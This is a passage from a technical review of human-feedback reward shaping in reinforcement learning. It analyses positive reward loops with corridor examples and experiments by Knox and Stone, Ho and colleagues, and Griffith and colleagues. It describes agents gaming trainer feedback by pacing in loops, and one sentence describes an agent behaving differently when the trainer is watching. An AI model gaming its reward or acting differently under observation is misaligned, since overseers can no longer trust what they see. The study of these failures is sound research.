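The argument for perfect labels assumed that the trainer goes on labelling forever, but in a task with a goal, the labels stop when the agent reaches it. The ±1 labels are equivalent to +1 for every step, right or wrong, plus −2 for every wrong step. The −2 is harmless because an optimal policy never incurs it, but the +1 rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, makes the same point about repeated per-step bonuses, which can favour longer trajectories or a delayed ending in tasks that terminate.

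This problem doesn't show up in the plain corridor, because the penalty for a step back roughly cancels the reward for the step forward. It appears if state 2 has a trapdoor that drops the agent to state 0. The trainer correctly says "wrong" once when the agent takes the trapdoor and "right" twice as it walks back to state 2, so each lap earns a net reward of +1 before discounting. At γ = 0.9, looping forever is worth 2.62 from state 2, well below the 11 for stepping into the goal. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth 32.66, and the optimal agent never finishes.

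A trainer who only punishes avoids the problem. If optimal actions receive 0 and all others receive −1, an optimal policy has a return of 0 and every other policy has a negative return, whether or not the episode ends.

### Praise without blame

The opposite habit is the dangerous one. A trainer who says "right" after each step to the right and nothing after a step to the left gives the learner +1 and 0. This is the progress bonus from the discussion of the theorem, with a person supplying it, and it has the same one-sidedness as the bicycle reward of Randløv and Alstrøm. At γ = 0.9 a praise of 1 did no harm in the corridor. That result depends heavily on the discount factor:

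| γ | Walking from state 0 to the goal | Pacing between states 0 and 1 forever | Praise above which pacing is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.81 | 5.26 | 2.68 |
| 0.95 | 11.88 | 10.26 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 12.77 | 50.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 12.98 | 500.25 | 0.02 |

With a praise of 1, the optimal policy changes at a γ of about 0.956. Above that, an agent one step from the goal does better to turn back and pace between states 1 and 2. Walking to the goal is worth at most 13, but the value of pacing grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Designers choose a γ close to 1 when the reward is many steps away, which is also when they most want a trainer's help.

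### Silence at random

Suppose the trainer responds to each step with the same probability L, and every response is correct. The average human reward for a step is then L × F. If F has the potential Φ, the average has the potential LΦ, so it is also potential-based. In the undiscounted corridor with L = 0.1, the labels average +0.1 and −0.1, and the potentials are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0. Optimal policies depend only on the average reward for each step, so missing feedback of this kind doesn't violate the condition.

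A single lap can still yield a net gain. At L = 0.5, an agent that steps from state 1 to state 2 and back receives only the praise a quarter of the time and only the reprimand another quarter of the time. Q-learning with a suitably shrinking learning rate averages over these chance outcomes.

This averaging requires a new response, or a new silence, on every step. Some learners store the feedback instead. In the reward shaping that Griffith and colleagues tested, the learner keeps a table H[s, a] of the feedback on each action in each state, and adds B[s, a] × H[s, a] to the task reward whenever the agent repeats that action in that state. The weight B rises with each new signal and decays at other times. An action that the trainer has praised once therefore keeps earning extra reward, while an action the trainer hasn't judged earns none.

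At L = 0.1, an agent has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of making ten wrong moves without a reprimand. If it has gone back and forth between states 1 and 2 ten times, the probability that the table holds praise for the step right and nothing for the step left is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 23%. While that lasts and the weight is near 1, the agent is in the praise-only corridor, where it should never finish at γ = 0.99. Griffith and colleagues reported that their reward-shaping learner could end up in infinite loops when feedback was infrequent or inconsistent.

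If the trainer keeps watching, the gap closes by itself, because every lap is another chance of a reprimand. At L = 0.1, the probability of no reprimand falls below 1% after 44 wrong moves. A reviewer of the paper by Griffith and colleagues asked for results at likelihoods under 1%, which the experiments did not cover. At L = 0.01, the probability of no reprimand is still 90% after ten wrong moves and takes 459 to fall below 1%. Few trainers would watch that long, and if the trainer stops before giving a reprimand, the gap stays in the table.

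### Silence with a pattern

Missing feedback is seldom random. Let p be the probability that the trainer praises a step to the right and q the probability that the trainer reprimands a step to the left. With no discounting, each loop of one step right and one step left earns p − q on average. A trainer with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 gives the agent an average of 0.6 per loop, even though all the feedback is correct. At γ = 0.99, a trainer who praises 80% of steps to the right has to reprimand at least 58% of steps to the left to keep the goal worth reaching.

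Navidi expects the opposite pattern. She argues that trainers have limited patience and mostly stop praising the agent while it is acting correctly. Her design assumes this, but she offers no measurements for it. If it holds, p is smaller than q and loops lose reward, which is the safe direction in the corridor. In the extreme case, the trainer only punishes. Her system also records a neutral value of zero both when the teacher is absent and when the teacher prefers not to give an opinion, so the learner can't distinguish the two cases.

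An even-handed trainer can cause the same problem by responding more often in some states than in others. Suppose the trainer responds to 80% of steps from state 1 but only 20% of steps from state 2, perhaps because the end of the corridor is harder to see. With no discounting, stepping from state 1 to state 2 earns 0.8 on average and stepping back loses 0.2. The agent therefore gains an average of 0.6 each time it moves back and forth instead of going to the goal. A single probability L for all states can't represent this difference in response rates.

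### Random errors and systematic ones

Mistakes divide in the same way. If each label is correct with probability C and has the wrong sign otherwise, independently of the step, the average label is

C × F − (1 − C) × F = (2C − 1) × F

This again only rescales the signal, so a potential-based F remains potential-based. The average is 0.6 of its full size when C is 0.8, and 0.1 when C is 0.55. If feedback is also missing at random, the factor is L(2C − 1).

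The optimum stays the same, but noise makes it harder for the learner to find, because each label is still +1 or −1, however small the average. At C = 0.8, about seven labels on the same step are enough to put their average two standard errors from zero. At C = 0.55, it takes about 400. If a trainer instead responds to one step in ten and is never wrong, the average is also 0.1 of full size, but the first label is enough to establish its sign.

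Storing labels makes random errors worse too. If the learner keeps only the latest label for each action, the probability that it has "right" stored for both the step from state 1 to state 2 and the step back is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at C = 0.8, and about 0.25 at C = 0.55. Pacing between the two states then earns +1 on every step, and its discounted value at γ = 0.99 is 100 until the trainer corrects the mistake.

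Systematic errors don't average out at all. Suppose the trainer always misjudges one particular step in the corridor and is right about the other four. If the agent takes all five steps equally often, C is 0.8, the same as for a trainer who slips at random a fifth of the time. At γ = 0.99, what happens depends on which step it is:

- If the trainer always praises the step left from state 1 or from state 2, the agent can earn +1 on every step by pacing, and the optimal policy never reaches the goal.
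- If the trainer always scolds one of the three steps to the right, "always right" remains the only optimal policy.

At γ = 0.9, even the misplaced praise doesn't change the optimal policy, but it cuts the margin for stepping left from 1.9 to 0.19 in state 2, or from 1.71 to 0.17 in state 1, depending on which step the trainer gets wrong. Further feedback makes no difference, because it repeats the same mistake. So a trainer's C alone doesn't determine whether the feedback is safe.

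The reviewer who asked about low likelihoods also worried that people may be systematically inconsistent, and gave an example in which the inconsistency is deliberate. To teach a rat to pull a chain, an experimenter rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and then only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that with their method, Advise, such feedback would guide exploration, and that the policy the agent learns from the environment's reward should produce the right behaviour once the feedback subsides. That is a reasonable answer for Advise, which keeps the labels out of the reward. It doesn't work for a learner that adds the labels to its reward, because the rat benefits from continuing to approach the chain as long as the experimenter rewards it for doing so.

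The reviewer suspected that much inconsistency is really delay, with a trainer's praise arriving after the agent has done something else. Suppose every label lands one step late. This makes no difference to an agent walking straight to the goal. But an agent pacing between states 1 and 2 receives the praise for its step right while it is stepping left, and the reprimand for its step left while it is stepping right. With no discounting, a lap still adds up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by pacing. However, the learner can credit praise to the wrong action, depending on how the agent has been behaving. Griffith and colleagues left this problem for future work. Navidi notes that the delay also varies with the trainer's personality and knowledge, the complexity of the environment and the ambiguity of the action.

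### Feedback that changes while the agent learns

Every trainer discussed so far has had a fixed habit, so the average reward for each step has also been fixed. But people tire, and they change their standards as the agent improves. Their feedback is then no longer a function of the step alone, so the 1999 theorem doesn't apply to it in either direction.

Drift with time alone turns out to be fairly mild. Suppose the trainer's labels are always correct but the probability of a response changes from L₀ on the first step to L₁ on the next, and so on. With no discounting, the average human reward on a route to the goal adds up to

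−L₀Φ(s₀) + (L₀ − L₁)Φ(s₁) + (L₁ − L₂)Φ(s₂) + …

All the potentials before the goal are negative. If the trainer is losing interest, each difference in brackets is positive, so every extra step before the goal reduces the agent's return and gives it a reason to hurry. If the trainer is becoming more attentive, the agent gains by waiting, though never by more than 3 in total. For example, suppose the trainer responds to 10% of the first ten steps and 90% after that. An agent that paces for ten steps and then walks to the goal collects about 2.7 in praise, compared with 0.3 if it goes straight there. At γ = 0.99, the agent gains about 2.1 in discounted praise by waiting and loses 0.94 in task reward.

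There is no such limit if the trainer's attention comes and goes. An agent that could detect when the trainer was watching could collect praise indefinitely by stepping right when watched and left when not.

Bahrpeyma sets out when a changing signal can keep the guarantee. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee holds if the shaping reward for a step is γ times the new potential of the state the agent enters, minus the old potential of the state it leaves. A trainer whose attention fades doesn't meet this condition, because fading multiplies the whole difference by one weight, while the condition requires each potential to have the weight from its own time. A signal that depends only on time can at least be treated as fixed if time is added to the state. Bahrpeyma warns against claiming invariance in the original task when the signal depends on the learner's own estimates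 or current policy, because it does not follow.

Human feedback may well belong to that last kind. Bahrpeyma cites work by James MacGlashan and colleagues showing that trainers tend to reward improvement on what the agent can currently do, so an action that a trainer praises in a novice may get no praise in an expert. If a trainer praises each recovery from a mistake but overlooks the mistake itself, then with no discounting, an agent that keeps making and correcting mistakes earns +1 each time, while an agent that makes none earns nothing.

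### How much of the claim stands

Griffith and colleagues are right that human feedback will hardly ever be potential-based, but their two reasons, that it is infrequent and inconsistent, need qualifying. Infrequent feedback violates the condition when the missing labels follow a pattern, or when the learner stores labels and treats the missing ones as zeros. Inconsistent feedback violates it when the errors are systematic, or when the learner stores them. A learner that averages fresh signals can tolerate any amount of purely random missing feedback if it has enough time, and also random error as long as C, the probability that a label is correct, stays above 0.5. They don't mention that, with discounting, even a perfect trainer's labels are not potential-based.

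Violating the condition is also less serious than it sounds, because the designer loses only the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every possible task. With the reward of 10 at the goal and labels of ±1, none of the faults above would change the optimal policy in the corridor at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 many of them would, nearly always because the agent can repeat a loop in which it receives more praise than blame.

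## The feedback people give, and what a reward-maximising learner does with it

To test whether human trainers leave loops in which praise outweighs blame, researchers have had volunteers train simulated robots, cars and dogs.

### Trainers praise more than they scold

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 states with two to seven actions in each, and the robot learned by Q-learning with a γ of 0.75. The trainers could give feedback but not instructions. They dragged the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, and the program turned the message into a number between −1 and 1.

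On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers already leaned positive in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot was behaving correctly, which counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial suspicion that the robot was earning more praise as it improved. The paper offers two other explanations. Trainers may have felt the robot needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because a Q-learner doesn't react to it immediately, so it seemed to have been ignored.

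Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) presents more evidence of the same bias. They report that 16 of 18 trainers in Thomaz and Breazeal's work gave more positive than negative rewards during the first quarter of training. They also added up the rewards from their earlier TAMER experiments, in which 27 people taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 taught one to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more positive reward than negative.

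The total feedback over a session doesn't show whether a learner can gain reward by going round a loop. That depends on the balance of praise and criticism over a round trip back to the same state, and even a perfectly even-handed trainer will mostly praise an agent that mostly does the right thing. The feedback that Tetris trainers gave to hopeless agents does suggest that people praise more than the behaviour deserves.

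The robot cook study also showed that praise can arrive too early as well as too late. According to the instructions, trainers could click on an object while sending a message to give feedback about that object. Yet 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, a state that no useful step of the recipe would lead to. Thomaz and colleagues conclude that these trainers were telling the robot what to pick up next, but the program credited the message to whatever the robot had just done.

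Trainers didn't lose interest. They gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session as they came to believe that their feedback was working. This may not contradict Navidi's design, which assumes that trainers stop giving feedback once the agent acts correctly, because these sessions ended when the trainer was satisfied and so included little time with a fully trained robot.

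Seventeen of the 18 trainers succeeded in teaching the task. The discount factor of γ = 0.75 probably helped. It limits the discounted return from a reward of 1 on every step forever to 4, so the learner could gain little from repeating a loop of praised actions.

### Replaying trainers' judgements at different discount factors

Knox and Stone suspected that the positive bias would do severe harm as γ approached 1, because the value of repeating any loop with positive net reward then grows without limit. They call this the positive circuits problem.

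Their first test used feedback from the 19 people who had trained an agent on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must accelerate back and forth across two hills to reach the top of one. The trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. For each trainer, Knox and Stone fitted a model that predicts the human reward for any state and action. They then used the model's predictions as a new learner's only reward, so they could test the same trainer's judgements at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each learner trained for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps, and they measured its final performance over the last 500 episodes.

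At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, with the car using up its 400 steps in every final episode. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 performed this badly. Average performance was best at low discount factors and declined as γ rose.

For all 19 models, the learner earned more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 of them, every discount factor that led to the worst possible driving also earned more reward than any discount factor that led to better driving, and the three exceptions missed by 15% or less. So the bad driving wasn't a failure to maximise the reward. Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circuits.

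In the learning curves at γ = 1, the agents drove well at first, for a period that varied from model to model, and then quickly fell to the worst possible performance. A brief test could miss this failure, because a learner has to discover a loop before it can exploit it.

Knox and Stone point out a weakness in this test. The trainers had originally taught a TAMER agent, which maximises only the next reward. People probably adjust their feedback to the learner, so they might have given different feedback to an agent that planned far ahead. Knox and Stone are also confident only about the results at γ = 0 and γ = 1, because a different algorithm might have found better policies at the values in between.

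### Training a live agent that looks ahead

Knox and Stone's second experiment met the first objection by having people train an agent that used the discount factor under test from the start. The task was a maze-like grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. The agent knew the layout and replanned about 40 times per move, so its behaviour followed the trainer's latest feedback almost immediately. Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned each one a discount factor γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The final analysis included 42 trainers. Each session ended once the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

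The share of trainers whose agents reached the goal all five times fell as γ rose. The difference from γ = 0 was highly significant at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and significant at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.0325), but there was no detectable difference at γ = 0.7. Each group had only seven to ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect at 0.7.

In each group, the trainers whose agents never reached the goal had all given a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any trainer whose agent reached it. The highest ratio that still allowed success was lower for higher values of γ, which give more weight to future reward.

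Two-thirds of the 42 trainers gave more positive reward than negative. Knox and Stone examined the reward model from each session and found at least one loop with positive net reward in 35 of them. These loops occurred whatever γ the trainer had worked with, and at γ = 1 each would have kept an optimal agent from the goal. All 28 mostly positive trainers had created such a loop, as had half of the other 14. The remaining seven trainers each gave at least 1.6 times as much punishment as reward.

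The grid models also handled steps without feedback differently from the mountain-car models. The mountain-car models changed only when the trainer pressed a key. The grid models updated on every step, so a step without feedback pulled the prediction towards zero. Positive loops appeared in both experiments.

### A dog, a path and a flowerbed

Knox and Stone's loops arise in a fitted model, which smooths a person's feedback over neighbouring states. Ho, Cushman and colleagues looked for loops in the feedback itself in their 2019 paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

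The task is set in a three-by-three yard of tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left and should reach the house at the top right without entering the garden, which covers the four tiles at the bottom right. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

In the first experiment, 39 Mechanical Turk participants each watched 24 short clips, one for every possible step from every tile. Each clip showed a different dog, so that nobody would think of the steps as one dog's progress. After each clip, the participant responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

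Even a trainer who rewards every correct step and punishes every wrong one creates a loop here. Suppose the dog goes up twice and right once along the path, down twice through the garden, then left to where it started. The first three steps are correct, the next two are wrong, and the last is correct because it leaves the garden. With labels of +1 and −1, the lap earns a net reward of 2, which is the same problem as the trapdoor in the corridor.

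Ho and colleagues had chosen this six-step loop in advance, and participants' total feedback on it averaged +1.20 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61).

That figure assumes that a treat is exactly twice as good as praise, which a participant might not have had in mind. Ho and colleagues therefore asked participants what a dog would prefer, for instance whether it would choose two scoldings and four praises over nothing, and 35 of the 39 thought it would. They then counted a loop through the garden as positive only if the participant's own answers implied a net gain for the dog, and a back-and-forth loop on the path only if both steps earned something positive. By this test, 36 of the 39 participants created at least one positive loop.

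With γ below 1, a loop can have positive net reward and still be worth less than finishing, as in the corridor at γ = 0.9. A third analysis by Ho and colleagues accounts for this. For each participant, they computed the policy that maximises the discounted total of that person's feedback, then checked whether a dog following it would ever return to a tile it had already visited. At γ = 0.99 this happened for 38 of the 39 participants, and the result held across a range of discount factors.

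These participants' praise and scolding nearly balanced, with an average response of −0.03 over all 24 steps. Each participant judged every possible step exactly once, including all the wrong ones, whereas the trainers in the earlier studies judged whatever the agent did. The loops therefore come from rewarding steps that the agent can repeat after going back, and don't depend on trainers being generous.

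Ho and colleagues also grouped participants by the pattern of their feedback. One group of 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. A second group of 16 seemed to judge the tile that the dog stepped onto, rewarding any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, and punishing steps into the garden. This second style is worse for training a reward-maximising dog, because the dog can collect treats by walking back and forth on the path without being scolded. Eleven of those 16 participants had mentioned the house when describing the goal beforehand, so most of them had understood the task. The remaining eight participants fell into smaller groups.

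*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, used a different measure of similarity and found groups of 17, 17 and 5. The two styles appear in both analyses, but the group sizes evidently depend on the method. In the 2015 analysis, only one participant gave the pattern of feedback that would suit a reward-maximising learner.

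People created positive loops about equally often with physical and verbal feedback, even though a shock might be seen as a punishment and a scolding as a message. A follow-up with 80 new participants gave half of them a purely physical scale, running from a shock through a tap and a rub to a biscuit, and the other half a purely verbal scale. Of the 40 participants given the physical scale, 36 created positive loops, compared with 35 of the 40 given the verbal scale.

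### Whether the praise fades in time

Trainers might reward each step while the dog is learning, then withdraw the reward once it knows the way. A loop that stopped yielding reward in this way would be much less dangerous. The second set of experiments tested this with a single dog that appeared to learn over several "days". It actually followed the same script for every participant, wandering at first, then improving, and finally walking the route perfectly. On or near the last day, it walked the six-step loop through the garden.

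All 37 participants in the first version rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback, and their daily estimates of its ability closely followed its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95.

| Experience with the dog | Participants | Average feedback on the six-step loop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, separate steps by different dogs | 39 | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
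| Two days in a row of perfect behaviour | 37 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| Seven days in a row of perfect behaviour | 41 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

The total reward people give for the loop shrinks over time. According to the 2015 report, 24 of the 37 participants still gave a positive total after two perfect days. After seven perfect days, the average total was no longer distinguishable from zero. The reward for each correct step along the path had also fallen, but only to about 0.43 on a scale where praise is 0.5.

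Ho and colleagues treat this as support for their view, arguing that someone who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made it negative. They also note that the last figure covers only one loop and that others may have remained. There is also a practical reason not to rely on fading, because the average loop closed only after the dog had behaved perfectly for a week, which it was scripted to do. A learner that maximised the feedback would have found a loop long before then, and the trainers would have had no week of perfect behaviour to respond to.

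### Learners that respond

The third set of experiments replaced the script with real learning algorithms. Each of three versions had 180 participants, divided among six algorithms. Participants trained their learner for ten days, with up to ten steps a day.

Four of the algorithms maximised the feedback as reward. Two used Q-learning, and two were given the layout of the yard and planned ahead using their estimates of the feedback for each step. In each pair, one started with neutral estimates and the other with optimistic ones, which led it to explore more. The remaining two treated the feedback as evidence about what the trainer wanted. One of these started by assigning equal probability to all 2,592 possible target policies. After each response from the trainer, it raised the probability of the policies that would explain the response, then took the action most likely to be correct.

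Before recruiting participants, Ho and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated teachers with each algorithm and each of two fixed styles of feedback. One style gave a large reward for entering the house along the path, moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards, and nothing for correct steps in between. It eventually taught all six learners. The other style rewarded each correct step and worked mainly with the learners that treated feedback as evidence. A reward-maximising dog could therefore be taught in the time available if the teacher held back the reward until the end.

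In the first version of the experiment, the human trainers taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path about equally well, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The reward-maximising learners stayed out in the yard collecting rewards.

More capable reward maximisers tended to produce worse results. Planners did worse than Q-learners in all three versions, and optimistic learners did worse than neutral ones in the first two. The weaker algorithms were more likely to walk into the house because they got stuck on a fairly good policy and never discovered the higher-reward loop.

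In the first version, the dogs took a random step 20% of the time, which might have hidden the looping from the trainers. The second version removed the random steps, and the third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without treading mud into a white carpet. All three versions had the same main result.

The trainers didn't reduce the rewards that the learners were exploiting. Ho and colleagues compared feedback for the three correct steps before the house and found no difference in average reward between planners and Q-learners, though in the first version the planners, which were better at exploiting loops, received slightly more.

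This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone, whose successful trainers gave a lower ratio of praise to blame at higher discount factors. One of these trainers, working at γ = 0.9, wrote that only the punishment key had worked. But the two studies measured different things. Knox and Stone compared total praise with total blame, and a looping agent makes more mistakes for a trainer to punish. Ho and colleagues looked only at the reward for correct steps. Trainers may well punish a misbehaving agent more often without rewarding its correct steps any less. Selection also explains some of Knox and Stone's correlation, as they acknowledge, because the generous trainers at high γ mostly failed and were left out of the comparison.

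### Signals or incentives

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate. On this view, a trainer gives a dog a treat to tell it that a step was correct, and expects it to work out the rest. A trainer using treats as incentives would instead ask what the dog will do to get more of them.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues had already argued in *Social is special* (2017) that learners do better to take feedback this way. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student's short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading his work. A learner that wrote clearly only to collect praise would stop when the praise stopped, just as an animal would eventually abandon a path that no longer led to honey.

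The loops alone are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. Randløv and Alstrøm were setting incentives when they rewarded their bicycle agent for riding towards the goal, and they still created a positive loop. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. A participant in the first experiment who meant the treats as incentives but didn't foresee the loop would have given the same feedback.

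The third set of experiments partly answers this, because participants could see the loops and kept rewarding them, with a bonus supposedly at stake. Even so, ten short days may not be enough for participants to work out why a dog won't go indoors. Perhaps many of them had no theory of the learner and judged each step on its merits.

Ho and colleagues also accept that the two uses can mix. If a treat were purely a sign, people could just as well agree that it meant "wrong", which seems intuitively unlikely, so the pleasantness of the reward must matter too. The group that judged tiles is a further complication, since neither original hypothesis predicted it.

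None of this matters much to someone building a reward-maximising learner, because nearly all the trainers gave feedback with reward loops in it, whatever they had in mind. Correct/incorrect feedback suits a learner that treats labels as judgements of the action, as Griffith and colleagues and others had already tried. Heavy discounting also avoids the loops, but limits how far ahead the agent can plan.

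### How far the results carry over

In the dog experiments and the live grid experiment, online workers taught simulated learners in small worlds. Every dog experiment used the same nine-tile map, which Ho and colleagues had designed so that sensible step-by-step feedback would create a loop. The high counts therefore show how people respond when such a loop is available, but not how common these loops are in other tasks. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create loops that their children learn to exploit.

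Participants in the dog experiments were also asked to respond after every step. The response scale included an option to do nothing, but only about a tenth of responses in the first experiment fell near it, so these experiments can't show what happens when a trainer looks away or gets bored.

Knox and Stone also caution that a different assignment of keys to numbers, different instructions or a different algorithm might have produced qualitatively different results, and they don't claim to have shown that a γ of 0 is best in general.

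More basically, the mountain-car, grid and dog studies are limited as evidence about shaping because human feedback replaced the task reward, so only the trainer rewarded the agent for reaching the goal. In shaping proper, the agent also receives a task reward, and the same feedback could be harmless, depending on the size of that reward.

Suppose the trainer in the yard gives +1 for each correct step, including any step out of the garden, and −1 for each wrong one. The best loop covers four tiles, going up and right along the path, down into the garden, and left back onto the path, for a net reward of 2 per lap. For the dog to prefer the house, entering it must bring a task reward, on top of the trainer's feedback, of more than about 3.2 at γ = 0.9, about 48 at 0.99 and about 498 at 0.999. At γ = 1 no finite task reward is enough.

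## Ad hoc corrections: scaling, fading and discounting the human reward

The task reward needed to bring the dog indoors depends on numbers the designer chooses. At γ = 0.99, the reward for going inside must exceed about 48 if each "right" counts as 1, but only about 4.8 if each counts as 0.1. The designer can also withdraw the human reward after a while, lower γ, or change what the learner experiences when an episode ends. Researchers have used all of these methods, mostly by trial and error. Griffith and colleagues describe the usual way of turning "right" into a number as a manual process that yields ad hoc approximations for specific domains.

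### The size of a "right"

Cobot, a program that ran as a character in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, was an early case. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) describe in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* how it learned from the people around it. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine social actions, such as starting a topic of conversation, introducing two users or staying silent. Any user could then type "reward" or "punish", which the program turned into a positive or negative number. Users had been hugging and spanking Cobot with LambdaMOO's ordinary commands long before it could learn, so the designers also counted hugs and spanks, but at a lower value that they had no theory to determine.

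People also used the same scale differently. A user could reward one action several times, and the program added up the amounts. User M, one of the most active trainers, gave feedback on 594 actions, with an average size of about 1.02, while User S gave feedback on 69, with an average size of about 1.54. Isbell and colleagues avoided weighing one person against another in a single sum by having Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was in the room. This also limited the influence of the few people who trained it a lot. Shelton (2000) warns in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* that combining several sources of reward into one number can throw away vital information and lead to incorrect solutions.

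Most later projects chose +1 and −1. Knox and Stone (2014) did so in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, and note that earlier work used similar values, including the 2010 project in which Ana Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a robot by voice. Knox and Stone told their trainers that pressing a key faster meant stronger feedback, but not what number a key press stood for.

When there is also a task reward, the right size for the human reward depends on the task. Griffith and colleagues tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in small versions of the arcade games Pac-Man and Frogger, both of which give 500 points for winning and subtract 1 per step. They settled on 100 for Pac-Man and 1 for Frogger, where anything above 1 sent the agent into infinite loops. With a reward of 1 at full weight, praise on every step of a loop only cancels the step penalty. With a reward of 10, the loop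 earns 9 per step, which adds up to 900 at their γ of 0.99, more than the agent gets for crossing the road. The Pac-Man agent also looped, stepping back and forth between adjacent cells, but a reward of 100 was still usable because the ghost drove the agent off when it came near.

A small enough human reward cannot make a suboptimal policy optimal. If every human reward lies between −m and m, the discounted total lies between −m/(1 − γ) and m/(1 − γ), so it can favour one policy over another by at most 2m/(1 − γ). If every mistake in the task reduces the return by more than that, every policy that is optimal with the human reward is also optimal without it. In the corridor, the smallest loss from a mistake is 1.71 at γ = 0.9, so m can be as large as 0.085. At γ = 0.99 the smallest loss is only about 0.2, so m has to stay below 0.001, even though the reward at the goal is 10.

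This guarantee holds whatever feedback the trainer gives. However, the designer needs to know the smallest loss in return from a suboptimal action, which requires knowing the Q-values. A reward that small would also be hard for a learner to detect in any task with random outcomes.

### When trainers give less feedback

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months of the experiment, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was the wrong measure. User M liked roll calls, a word game in which one user announces a complaint and others join in. The policy Cobot learned for M chose roll calls 99% of the time, but M gave less and less feedback as Cobot learned it. Satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish the occasional mistake.

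Griffith and colleagues credit the Cobot papers with a drift parameter that accounts for this tendency. The 2000 paper describes the drift but contains no such parameter, and Isbell and colleagues write that they have no simple answers to a set of difficulties that includes drift. A correction could divide each signal by L, the current likelihood of feedback, which would restore the average to that of a trainer who responds at every step. In the corridor, a "right" from a trainer who now responds to one step in ten would count as 10.

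The designer has to estimate L as it changes, and errors have large effects. After the correction, one mistaken key press from that trainer counts for as much as reaching the goal. The correction also fixes less than it seems to. An earlier calculation showed that a trainer who loses interest gives the agent a reason to hurry, so fading attention is not the dangerous kind of drift. At best, the correction recovers the labels of a perfectly attentive trainer, which are still not potential-based when the task has discounting.

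Drift can also happen because people change their minds, and a rising weight is then the wrong response. Isbell and colleagues found that LambdaMOO users valued novelty, so a popular feature could become irritating. In that case the old signals are misleading, and the learner should forget them. TAMER does this by giving recent feedback more influence on its model of the trainer. Cobot handled part of the problem by recording in its state whether it had already used its current roll-call text. User O disliked repeated roll calls in particular, and Cobot's policy for O came to depend on that record.

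### Fading the human reward out

A designer who can't find a safe size can make the human reward temporary. In the scheme that Griffith and colleagues tested, the learner receives

R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + B[s, a] × H[s, a]

where H and B are the stored feedback and its weight, as before. B rises by b with each new comment and decays by d on every other step. Griffith and colleagues set b to 1 and d to 0.001. If each decay subtracts d, the weight from a single comment is gone after 1,000 steps.

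Once B has reached zero everywhere, the learner receives only the task reward. Q-learning then continues from the value estimates learned with the human reward. If the agent keeps exploring and its learning rate has not already shrunk too far, it eventually recovers the original optimum, however bad the feedback was.

Until then, nothing stops the agent from pacing back and forth to collect praise. Suppose that in the corridor, with γ = 0.99, praise of 1 is stored for every step to the right and nothing for steps to the left, and the trainer has just stopped giving feedback. Another lap between states 2 and 1 is worthwhile as long as the praise is above about 0.21, so an agent that maximised its return perfectly would pace for about 790 steps before finishing a task that takes three. Cutting the praise off abruptly ends the pacing sooner, but not immediately. If the agent has learned to value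 pacing at about 50, that estimate shrinks by 1% per step even with a learning rate of 1, and takes about 160 steps to fall below the goal reward of 10.

The weight also fades only if the trainer stops commenting. Suppose a trainer who only gives praise watches the agent pace back and forth and praises one step in ten. The agent steps right on every other step, so that action earns praise about once in 20 steps. Each comment adds 1 to the weight, while 20 steps of decay remove only 0.02, so pacing keeps drawing the praise that makes it rewarding.

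The right decay rate depends on how long the learner needs to solve the task without help, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Griffith and colleagues showed this by keeping b and d fixed and enlarging Frogger from a 4 × 4 grid with two cars to a 6 × 6 grid with four, which has 33,360 states. All three of the tested methods that use B, including reward shaping, performed about the same on the larger grid as a learner with no feedback. With five actions per state, the table has 166,800 entries. An agent that visited them equally often would return to each one every 166,800 steps on average, which is about 166 times as long as a comment takes to lose its weight.

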